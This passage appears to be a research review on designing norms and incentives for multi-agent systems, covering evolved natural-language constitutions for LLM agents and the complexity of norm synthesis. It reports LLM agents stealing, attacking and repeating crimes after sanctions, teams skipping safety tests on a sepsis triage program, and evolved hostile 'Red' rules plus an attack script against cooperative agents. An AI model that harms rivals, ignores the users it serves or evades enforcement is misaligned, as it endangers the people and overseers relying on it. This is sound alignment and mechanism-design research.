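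Koster and colleagues tested whether the human data mattered by training a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. This rule gave most of the pool to the three poor players, who formed a majority. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. In the vote, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human play. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular, so training on simulated players was good enough in that case.

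Winning votes is a questionable goal in itself because, as the researchers acknowledge, a majority can vote to exploit a minority. This happened in a small version of the LLM Economist in which workers elected the planner. Two of the three workers kept voting for each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), took the players' total earnings as its goal. A planner hands out tokens from a shared pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned tokens grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If the planner gives everyone the same amount, players have little reason to return anything, and the pool usually runs out. If it gives tokens in proportion to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing in the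 next round, so they have nothing to return and never receive tokens again.

The learned planner avoided both problems. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it excluded players who returned too little, but only for a few rounds. Players kept about 150% more in total than under proportional sharing, the best of the rival rules, and the Gini index was about 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4. In 65% of games, at least one player was still active after 40 rounds, and in more than half of those games all four were. Under proportional sharing, no game ended with all four players active.

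The Lucas critique is a serious worry for this approach, since the imitations learned from games played under older rules and people may behave differently when the rules change. But real players behaved almost exactly as the imitations had predicted, even under the new planner. This is the strongest evidence so far that a designer can predict how people will respond to an untried rule. However, the game was short and had only four players, who were strangers and had simple choices. Outside the game, people have many more ways to respond to a tax, such as changing jobs or hiring an accountant.

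Koster and colleagues then examined what the planner had learned and wrote a simple rule that imitates it. The rule sustained the pool about as well as the planner did, and players preferred it.

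## Searching for written rules for language-model agents

Designers can give language-model agents norms as plain sentences instead of numbers such as tax rates or fines. The genetic algorithm in the tax society could mix two tax rates to get a third, but rules like "be honest" and "deposit wood immediately" can't be averaged. A language model can instead produce new candidates by reading a set of rules, along with figures on how a simulated society fared under them, and writing a revised set.

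Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched this way for a constitution, meaning a ranked list of natural-language rules that every agent receives in its prompt. If two rules conflict, agents should follow the higher one. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a constitution from the current population, usually one that has scored well.
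2. Show it to a language model with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and ask for an improved version. The prompt suggests checking whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right and whether agents are wasting turns.
3. Run the society twice under the new constitution and average the scores.
4. Keep the new constitution if it beats a similar one or adds variety.

The search evolves three separate populations, called islands, of ten constitutions each in parallel for 30 iterations. Every five iterations, it copies the top fifth of each island to the next one, so good rules can spread without one island's bad rules ruining the others. Two runs with three islands reached best scores of 0.577 and 0.530, while three runs with a single island reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255. With only five runs, the difference could be due to luck.

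### The grid world and its score

Six agents live on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing or sending a message. It can also steal from another agent or attack it, and a quarter of attacks kill. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can improve its chances of surviving by harming a rival.

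Kumar and colleagues rate each run with a stability score:

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average progress on the two projects, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Negative totals count as zero. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed one third and the score can't exceed 0.6.

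| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Messages and gifts, share of actions | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written in one attempt by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The best score during the search was the 0.577 mentioned above, which came from only two runs. The 0.556 is an average of ten runs that include those two, so the other eight must average about 0.551, and the selection effect here is small.

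The productivity figures are harder to accept. With one elimination every ten turns, the six agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. Under the published rules, an agent gathers one unit per turn, yet the two projects need 300. Even agents that only gathered couldn't reach 91%. The program probably lets them collect or deposit more at once than described. All four constitutions presumably ran in the same program, so their ranking may still hold.

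The comparison with Claude's constitution is also less fair than it looks. The published prompt describes only the game, with no explicit winner, and omits the stability score, although Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective. The model that edited the evolved constitution was given the score every time. A fairer test would give Claude the formula for the score, ask for 30 constitutions and keep the best one. This would show how much the feedback adds beyond the extra attempts.

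### What the search found

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in this order:

1. If you are carrying a resource your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you are carrying nothing useful and standing on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Move towards the resource your team is furthest from completing.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
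6. Broadcast a location only if it holds at least two units of a needed resource.
7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent attacked you in the same turn.

Kumar and colleagues argue that these rules work because each one maps directly to an action. In one of their examples, an agent under the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution is holding wood. It reasons that honesty means sharing information, so it uses its turn to announce where it found the wood. Under the evolved rules, an agent in the same position deposits the wood. Its teammates can also predict this, so they have less need to talk.

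The order in which the rules appeared suggests a slightly different explanation, in which telling agents where to go mattered more than telling them to stop talking. The best score jumped from 0.254 at iteration 11 to 0.517 at iteration 18, when the search found the rule about moving towards the scarcest resource. Productivity had already reached 83% at that point, although agents were still spending a quarter of their actions on messages and gifts. "Deposit first" came at iteration 23 and added only 0.06. Silence is also unusually beneficial in this game, because sending a message uses up the whole turn.

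### Rules that agents vote for

Agents could also write their own rules. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared the two approaches in 180 runs, again with six agents and an Overseer. Some groups had no constitution and some had an evolved one. The rest started with a blank page, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote without debate. The first 90 runs covered three settings:

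| Setting | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 80 turns | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods game | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Evolved rules clearly did best in the grid world and the public goods game. The grid-world constitution is almost identical to the one in the earlier study, so that result is closer to a retest of old rules than a second discovery. In trading, the differences could easily be due to chance. Whether a deal is good depends on each trader's private needs, which no general rule can specify, and the search produced little more than advice to accept fair offers.

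The public goods game is the earlier token game played over 40 rounds, with a multiplier of 1.5. Players can also spend 1 token to punish another player, who then loses 3. The evolved constitution requires everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend one token punishing a player who contributed less, and to announce in each round that they will contribute fully. With six players, withholding everything gains a player 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 tokens. If three of the other five players punish them, they lose 9 tokens, which outweighs the gain.

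No group in the 30 voting runs adopted a rule of this kind. However, 29 of the groups adopted penalties, such as a 10% cut in the resource share of anyone who contributed too little. They left enforcement to the system, but no part of the program carried it out. The agents seem to have been willing to punish but mistaken about who would do it, whereas Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Also, only the public goods game had a dedicated punishment action, so just ten of the 30 groups had the obvious tool for a rule of this kind.

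### When cooperation stops paying

In the other 90 runs, Niranjani and colleagues kept the evolved rules fixed but lowered the game's multiplier from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0.75. At 0.75, a group that contributes everything turns 60 tokens into 45, so everyone would do better by keeping their tokens.

The last column below shows the calculated score if everybody kept everything and nobody punished. Productivity in this game is the players' average wealth divided by what a player would earn from full contribution over all 40 rounds. Because players are eliminated, the six take part in only 180 of a possible 240 player-rounds, so full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75 and a score of 0.475 at any multiplier.

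| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules | Everyone keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.600 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst. Their score barely changed because agents kept contributing nearly all their tokens, even when this destroyed a quarter of what they gave. The score did not reflect the drop in each player's earnings, from about 15 tokens a round to about 7.5. Groups that voted on their rules could see the new multiplier and adapt to it, but they also earned less than they would have by keeping their tokens.

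The calculated column also helps explain why the evolved rules did well. At a multiplier of 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth, yet groups without a constitution scored 0.05 less than groups with the evolved rules. The likely cause is punishment, which destroys 4 tokens for every one spent. The study's tables list conflict as zero in all these runs, but the individual scores add up only if some punishment took place. The evolved rules may therefore have helped partly by giving agents no reason to punish one another.

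This experiment is more a test of outdated rules than of evolution as a method, since a designer could rerun the search at the new multiplier. A designer who expects such changes could simulate several multipliers during the search, which might produce a conditional rule such as "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1". Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with evolved rules and letting the agents amend them.

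### Rules that evolve against an opponent

Constitutions may also have to withstand agents that follow hostile rules. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved two constitutions against each other for 30 generations. Three "Blue" agents started with cooperative rules, and three "Red" agents started with rules for free riding. The search revised each side's rules in turn.

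In the public goods game, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Both were close to the highest possible score, which is 0.8 because nobody dies in this version. The two sides also ended up nearly level at multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3. Kumar and colleagues credit Blue's punishments for turning the free riders into contributors, but a simpler explanation is that the score rewarded Red for a full pool and deducted points for free riding among Red's own members. When the researchers rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Blue averaged about 0.2.

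They found a similar problem in the grid world, where each side had its own building projects. When the search maximised Red's own score, Red mostly gathered resources and left Blue alone, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. Red worked against Blue only when the search maximised Red's score minus Blue's. Even then, Red never overtook a Blue team that used the seven evolved rules from the earlier study, and it trailed by 0.27 on average.

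But these rules are not safe against attack. A hand-written program of about 20 lines that walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks killed every Blue agent by turn 8. The search was poor at finding attacks. It also needed five runs per candidate instead of two to keep a purely hostile Red from drifting back to gathering.

Changing the environment protected Blue better than rewriting its rules might have. In one variant, an attacker succeeded 5% of the time alone and 60% with an ally next to the target. Red rarely managed to coordinate, and its average deficit grew to 0.66. Each result comes from a single evolutionary run, so the exact figures could easily change.

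### Written rules for working teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coder agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Single agents tended to favour catching cases over limiting cost. Teams running on the same model caught a smaller share of cases, 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

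Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on its own module, and teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several written remedies. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. The estimates below pool the models and show the gain in cases caught over an ordinary team:

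| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The manager publishes a safety specification | 15 |
| The manager names one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file | 26 |
| Both | 32 |
| A single agent does the whole job | 24 |

The specification made coders more cautious in their own modules but didn't get them to test the whole program more often. Having a lead did increase this testing, because checking the whole program was now one agent's job. Combining the specification with a lead was also the most reliable remedy when teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

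The search space for norm synthesis should therefore include roles. The seven grid-world rules apply to every agent, and rewording them would not produce a safety lead unless the editing model assigned one.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one setting, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get in only if a routine appointment moved. The agents often settled for a later date or a waiting list. The researchers gave them three instructions: never offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information even if it comes from another caller, and book before ending the call. The share of urgent cases handled correctly rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. With these instructions, both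 teams outperformed a single agent that worked for all the patients without them.

Written rules did much less for personal assistants that shared a group order. House rules against overriding others and checking out early improved the results, but the assistants still often ignored a user's request. Another assistant had nearly always passed the request on, but the message had reached the context of the assistant placing the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Because an assistant can't follow a rule about a message it hasn't read, Paliskara and colleagues had the platform block checkout until the assistant had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 73.1% succeeded with this block, compared with 45.5% without it.

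### Whether agents obey

The evidence on whether agents obey written rules is mixed. The agents in the multiplier experiment obeyed their constitution so closely that they made themselves poorer. By contrast, the unenforced ban on collusion in *Institutional AI* had no reliable effect across six combinations of models.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, give a more extreme example. They rebuilt Emergence World, a town simulation whose agents have a constitution that nothing enforces. In the original, one town settled into stable government by discussion, while all ten agents in the town running on Grok 4.1 Fast were dead within four days. Their rebuilt version used only Grok agents. When the system refused criminal actions before they took effect, it blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crimes occurred.

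Sanctions imposed after a crime didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. That agent's prompt had encouraged it to offend, so this case is harder than a typical one. The researchers also designed the system that blocked the crimes, although they registered their studies in advance and published every run.

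These studies suggest that a written rule works well when it names a concrete action, the agent has the information to carry it out, and the rest of the prompt doesn't conflict with the rule. If an agent has a strong reason to disobey, the designer must also enforce the rule. Fines may not be enough, because they deter only agents that take future penalties into account.

It is unknown how well the evolved rules would carry over to other agents. All three studies of evolved constitutions used groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, and the same model edited the rules. The rules may therefore suit that model's tendencies, such as chatting when told to be honest. A model that already deposits its wood without prompting would gain little from "deposit first". *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses a newer model, gpt-6-luna, and a population of 100 simulated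 farms. Each farm's agent reads its partner's constitution before agreeing to trade, and constitutions change through a self-improvement stage after every round, so there is no central designer. As an easy first check, a designer could test an evolved constitution on several models and on groups that mix them.

### What the stability score leaves out

Survival has a weight of 0.3 in the formula, and Kumar and colleagues describe it as protection for the worst-off. But the Overseer kills on a fixed schedule, so survival was the same under every constitution that avoided violence, which left the search almost no room to improve it. The second evolved rule requires each agent to deposit more than its lowest-depositing teammate, which can't save everyone because some agent always deposits the least.

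In the 80-turn grid world, the score depends little on survival. An agent is eliminated every ten turns, so none are left after turn 60, and Niranjani and colleagues report that no agent survived any run. One society still scored 0.500 because it finished both of its buildings first. In the public goods game, the score does not measure how wealth is divided. Neither setting rewards honesty or letting agents refuse a rule.

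Kumar and colleagues tested 27 combinations of weights, and the evolved rules always beat the "helpful, harmless, honest" ones. This is little evidence about the choice of values, because the evolved rules were at least as good on all three components, so they would have won with any positive weights.

Designers who search for written rules have an advantage over those who evolve tax rates because they can read the result. The full text of the seventh rule includes a reason for avoiding violence: "Minimizing conflict protects score." A reviewer can see that the rule treats peace as a way to earn points, and can rewrite it before giving it to agents that have no score.

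## Proving that norms work, and how hard that is to compute

Simulation only samples what agents might do, so it can miss rare failures. If a norm set leads to disaster in one run out of a thousand, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulated runs will show nothing wrong. If the designer has a complete model of the system, which lists every state, every action and the result of every joint action, a program can check all the possible paths and prove that a norm set works, or search for one that provably works. The search can take an extremely long time, and much of the research on these methods is about how long it takes.

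### Stating objectives and measuring difficulty

A proof needs an exact objective. Researchers usually write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Three sample formulas are:

- **G ¬collision**: there is never a collision. G means "always" and ¬ means "not".
- **G (request → F served)**: whenever a customer makes a request, the producer eventually serves it. F means "eventually".
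- **AG (request → EF served)**: whenever a customer makes a request, it remains possible that the producer will serve it. A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path".

The second and third formulas show what went wrong in the earlier example of the producer and two customers. As Huang and colleagues explain, a fixed ban on serving one customer violates the third formula. Having no ban satisfies the third but violates the second. Norms that keep track of whose turn it is satisfy both.

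Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the worst-case running time grows with the problem's size, n. Polynomial growth, such as n², is usually manageable. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all, but nobody has found one, and the known methods can take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

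Doubly exponential time means roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, which is 256 when n is 3, about 4 billion when n is 5, and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. If a problem is complete for doubly exponential time, then provably no method can solve every case in exponential time. NP-complete problems are strongly suspected to be hard, but nobody has proven it.

### Finding a useful social law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved in 1995 that finding a useful social law is NP-complete. They call a law useful if an agent can get from one important state, such as being at a loading bay, to another, whatever the other agents do. The designer can't judge each ban separately, because a ban that protects a robot from its neighbours may also block the robot's own route.

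Researchers later restated the problem in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can also express what a group of agents is able to bring about, such as "robots 1 and 2 can make sure the door stays open". According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge showed in 2007 that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete for ATL objectives in general. The decision takes only polynomial time if the objective is a statement about states with no temporal operators.

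Some temporal objectives are easy too. If the designer only wants to avoid collisions, a program can mark every collision state as bad, then repeatedly mark any state in which all joint actions lead to a bad state, until there are no more to mark. If the starting state is unmarked, the law can prescribe a safe joint action in each unmarked state. But such a law may keep all the robots parked. The problem becomes hard when the law must also leave agents able to reach their goals.

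Norms that change with circumstances are harder still to find. Huang and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for exponential time when a norm set can have an internal memory, such as a record of whose turn it is, and that this memory needs exponentially many states in the worst case. They also asked whether an agent that joins later can work out the current norms from what it observes. Testing whether it will succeed however it behaves takes polynomial time, but testing whether it could succeed by exploring cleverly is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

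### Learning a prohibition from recorded behaviour

A designer without a complete model may still have records of what agents did. Dell'Anna and colleagues start from a set of traces, which are sequences of states. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the system met its objective. They look for a prohibition with a trigger, a forbidden state and a deadline, like the school-zone speed limit described earlier. Every bad trace must violate the prohibition, and no good trace may.

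Sometimes no such norm exists. Dell'Anna and colleagues give this pair of traces:

- good: s₁, s₂, s₃
- bad: s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃

Suppose s₁ is a car standing in a junction, s₂ is the car leaving it and s₃ is the car driving away. Standing there for one step (s₁, s₂, s₃) is harmless, but standing there for two (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) causes a jam. A trace violates a prohibition if the trigger occurs, then the forbidden state, with no deadline in between. Any such pattern in the longer trace also occurs in the shorter one, so the harmless trace violates every prohibition that the harmful one does. Adding more norms of this type doesn't help. The designer has to add information to the states, such as how long the car has been waiting, so that the second step in the junction is a different state from the first.

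When a suitable norm does exist, finding it is NP-complete. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove this by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a set of traces. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The translation uses a state s, a state t, and two states for each variable: uᵢ, which stands for "xᵢ is true", and vᵢ, which stands for "xᵢ is false". The main traces are:

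| Trace | Label | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| s, t | Bad | s is a trigger and t is forbidden |
| s, vᵢ, t, s, uᵢ, t | Bad | At least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is not a deadline |
| s, vᵢ, uᵢ, t | Good | At least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is a deadline |
| s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t | Good | At least one of u₁, v₂ and u₃ is a deadline |

A few short good traces rule out other roles for these states. The second and third rows together make exactly one state in each pair a deadline, which sets each variable to true or false. The last row then encodes the sample clause. Finding a norm that fits all the traces therefore solves the 3SAT problem, so a fast method for finding norms would also solve 3SAT quickly.

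In this construction, the trigger and the forbidden state are obvious, and the only hard part is choosing the deadlines. With 40 variables there are about a trillion choices, although checking any one of them is quick. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that learning obligations is also NP-complete, as is revising an existing norm with as few changes as possible. Starting from a nearly correct norm therefore doesn't make the task easier in the worst case.

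### When agents follow their own goals

The results so far assume that agents obey. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) instead consider agents that pursue their own goals and a designer who can only tax their actions. Each agent has a goal written in temporal logic and will accept any cost to achieve it. If two outcomes both achieve the goal, or both fail to, the agent prefers the one with the lower average cost per step.

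In their example, two robots in an orchard have the single goal of never crashing. The designer wants them to pick apples and take them to a basket. Moving is free, so without taxes there are infinitely many Nash equilibria, including ones in which the robots never touch an apple. The designer can ask two questions:

- Is there a tax under which *some* equilibrium meets the designer's objective?
- Is there a tax under which *all* equilibria do?

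When the test covers all equilibria, Hyland and colleagues also require that at least one exists. Otherwise a tax could pass by removing every equilibrium, because a statement about all equilibria is trivially true when there are none (*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, 2020).

In this model, taxes can only select among the equilibria of the cost-free game, in which every cost is zero. If a set of strategies is not an equilibrium of that game, some agent is missing a goal it could achieve by switching strategy. That agent will switch no matter how high the tax, so the strategies are not an equilibrium under any tax. For example, no tax can make an orchard robot accept a crash it could avoid. A designer who needs agents to give up their own goals has to block actions instead.

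This fits the token game, where a tax makes full contribution an equilibrium. If the players only want to save tokens, removing the costs leaves them indifferent between all their options, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium of the cost-free game. A tax can then select any of these combinations.

Finding a tax under which some equilibrium meets the objective is complete for doubly exponential time. The tax itself is simple: it raises the cost of every action to the same amount. Costs then no longer affect anyone's choices, so the designer only has to check whether the cost-free game has an equilibrium that meets the objective. But this tax also leaves every bad equilibrium of that game in place, so the result is useful only if the designer can steer the agents to a good one, for example by recommending it.

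### Why a tax may need a memory

To remove the bad equilibria, a designer may need a tax that depends on what has happened before. Suppose the robots must never enter a certain room, and entering it incurs a tax of 1,000. The robots care about their average cost over an endless run. A single visit adds 0.001 to the average over a million steps, and this amount shrinks toward zero as the run continues, so no fixed tax, however large, deters a single visit. A history-dependent tax can charge 1 on every step after the first visit, which raises the long-run average by 1. Hyland and colleagues use a similar game to prove that history-dependent taxes can achieve objectives that fixed taxes can't.

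In practice the advantage may be smaller, because real systems don't run forever and a large one-off fine matters to an agent that cares about its total costs. Permanent punishment is also very harsh on an agent that enters the room by accident.

Even a tax with memory can't always remove every bad equilibrium. To remove one, the designer has to make some agent want to leave it. Suppose the only way out of bad outcome A is for agent 1 to switch to bad outcome B, and the only way out of B is for agent 1 to switch back. The tax can't make agent 1 prefer both B to A and A to B. If agent 2 can make the switch from B back to A instead, the designer can remove both equilibria by giving the two agents opposite preferences. Hyland and colleagues prove that when the set of bad outcomes is finite, the designer can remove them all if and only if there is a set of switches to make profitable that includes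 a way out of each bad outcome and has no cycle in which the same agent makes every switch.

In general there are infinitely many bad equilibria, and a tax might need infinite memory to remove them all. Hyland and colleagues showed that this problem is at least as hard as ensuring that some equilibrium is good. They conjectured, but did not prove, that it can't be solved in doubly exponential time. If the agents can only use strategies with bounded memory, the set of outcomes is finite, so the test for cycles applies.

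### Payments within a budget

Both questions become much easier if agents care only about their average payoff. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) study a designer who can add rewards to states, up to a fixed budget. They call this equilibrium design because the designer can only adjust the payoffs of an existing game, not create a new one.

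In one of their examples, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each move costs 1 and each delivery earns 3, and a delivery takes two moves, so a robot averages 0.5 per move. There are two equally short routes, and if both robots use the same one, they keep meeting in the middle. This is an equilibrium, since neither would earn more by changing route. The designer removes this equilibrium by adding 1 to the reward for each delivery a robot makes along its assigned route. A robot then averages 1 per move on its assigned route, so each robot keeps to its own route in every equilibrium.

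The main steps of their method for finding a good outcome in some equilibrium are:

1. Choose a way to divide the budget among agents and states.
2. For each agent, calculate the most it could earn if all the others joined forces against it.
3. Remove the moves at which an agent could deviate and still earn more than its target payoff, even with the others punishing it.
4. Look for a path through the remaining moves that meets the objective and gives every agent at least its target payoff.

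If such a path exists, it is an equilibrium outcome, because the threat of punishment keeps everyone on it. The last step can be very hard when the objective is a complicated formula, even if the budget is zero. A larger budget adds many choices in the first step. With two agents, ten states and a budget of ten whole units, there are already about 30 million ways to divide the money. The promises that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied have a similar problem. A formula gives the price of a single outcome, but when several outcomes are acceptable, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough.

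Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*, give the payment scheme a memory, so a delivery robot's reward can depend on which corridor it came through. The designer maximises a number, which the payments reduce, instead of satisfying a formula. The best scheme may need infinite memory, so they look for one that comes as close to the target improvement as the designer likes.

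The table compares how hard these problems are. The first two sample formulas are written in LTL (linear temporal logic). GR(1) is a restricted version of LTL for objectives of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening".

| Model | Good result in some equilibrium | Good result in all equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Hyland and colleagues: taxes, agents with LTL goals | Complete for doubly exponential time | At least as hard |
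| Gutierrez and colleagues: budget, LTL objective | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Gutierrez and colleagues: budget, GR(1) objective | NP-complete | One level above NP |
| Najib and Perelli: payments with memory | Polynomial, given instant answers to NP problems | The same |

Gutierrez and colleagues found that requiring a certain level of welfare, either for the group as a whole or for its worst-off member, doesn't move the budget problems into a harder complexity class. A designer who cares about equality can therefore include such a requirement without changing the worst-case difficulty much.

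All these models assume that agents don't randomise. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, proved that if agents can randomise, no program can decide, for every game with average payoffs, whether an equilibrium exists.

*Norm-based mechanism design*, by Bulling and Dastani, asks the same two questions about norms: whether some of the agents' rational behaviour will be good, and whether all of it will be. Alechina and colleagues (2022) synthesise norms that have a memory and can disable actions while the system is running. Disabling an action stops an agent from taking it even when it would serve the agent's own goal, which no tax in Hyland and colleagues' model can do. Najib and Perelli point out that designers who cannot enforce a norm may still be able to offer incentives, as with road pricing in London. Disabling actions and offering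 incentives are therefore complementary.

### When agents misreport their preferences

Bulling and Dastani assume that the designer knows what the agents want. If the designer has to ask, the agents may lie. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, study rules that choose an outcome from the agents' reported preferences when payments aren't possible. They consider only rules under which honesty is each agent's best policy. This restriction excludes no achievable outcome, because the designer can replace any rule that agents would manipulate with a program that takes their true preferences and manipulates the rule for them. The outcomes are the same, and no agent has a reason to lie to the program.

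Finding the best deterministic rule of this kind is NP-complete, even with two agents and a designer who only wants to maximise their total welfare. If the rule can use lotteries, the designer chooses probabilities instead of making yes-or-no decisions, and linear programming can find the best rule efficiently. That rule is never worse than the best deterministic one, and sometimes it is better. But agents have to accept that chance will settle some decisions, which may be unpopular when the stakes are high.

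Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, apply the same idea to social laws, but with payments. Each agent loses a fixed amount for every action the law forbids it, and only the agent knows this amount. The designer assigns a value to each property the law might secure and wants to maximise the total value minus the payments.

In their example, two agents share a storage device, and an error occurs if both write to it at once. Avoiding this error is worth 30 to the designer, and ten other properties are worth between 4 and 12 each. Agent 1 loses 10 for each forbidden action, and agent 2 loses 15. Three of the possible laws are:

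| Law | Value | Agents' costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| No writing while the other agent has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and an agent with control must write at once | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The middle law is the most profitable, although the last one has a higher value. But if the designer pays agents whatever costs they report, agent 1 can claim to lose 25 instead of 10. The middle law would still be the most profitable of the three, and agent 1 would keep the extra 15.

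The mechanism prevents this by separating an agent's payment from its own report. It inflates the reported costs by an amount that depends on how likely different costs are. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30, it doubles them. It then picks the law with the highest value after subtracting the inflated costs. Of these three, that is again the middle one, which scores 90 − 20 − 30 = 40. For each restricted action, the mechanism pays the agent the highest cost it could have reported and still been restricted. For agent 1 this is 14, because reporting 14 would lower the law's score to 90 − 28 − 30 = 32, the same as with no restrictions. For agent 2 it is 19. Agent 1 gets 14 whether it reports 5, 10 or 13, so it has no reason to lie. The designer pays 33 in total and makes a profit of 57, 8 less than if the costs had been public.

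Inflating the costs raises the designer's average profit, but it can rule out good laws. If agent 1 lost 15 per action instead of 10, the middle law would still be worth 60 more than it costs the agents, compared with 32 for having no restrictions. But inflation would reduce its score to 90 − 30 − 30 = 30, below the 32, so the mechanism would impose no restrictions and leave the error possible. A designer who cares about safety or the group's welfare more than saving money shouldn't maximise profit.

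Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best law is also at least as hard as any NP problem. They translate it into an integer program, the same type of problem that Serramia and colleagues used to select norms. To calculate the payment for an agent with three restricted actions, the program only has to find the best law that restricts three, two, one or none of the agent's actions, instead of testing every possible report.

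The mechanism assumes that every forbidden action costs an agent the same, and that the designer knows how likely different costs are. It also models forbidden actions as unavailable. If they were still available, an agent could collect its payment and then break the law, so the designer would also need sanctions.

### What worst-case results mean in practice

If a problem is NP-complete, a designer shouldn't expect a program that is fast on every input, but the designer's own instance may still be easy. Serramia and colleagues' selection problem is also NP-hard, yet a commercial solver handled many large instances of it. The hard trace sets in Dell'Anna and colleagues' proof encode logic puzzles, and there is little reason to expect traffic records to look like them. If only ten states could plausibly serve as a deadline, a program can try all 1,024 combinations.

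A low complexity class can also make a problem look easier than it is. Many of these results measure running time against the number of states in the model, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots on a 10 × 10 grid have about 10²⁰ possible arrangements, so even a program that looks at each state only once would take too long to be practical. The designer of such a system has to simplify the model before any of these methods can help, and the proof then applies only to the simplified version.

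Designers can often make the problem easier by requiring less. Writing the objective in GR(1) instead of LTL lowers the complexity of the budget problem for some equilibrium from PSPACE to NP. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest looking for norms that classify most traces correctly instead of all. This also makes sense because real labels contain mistakes.

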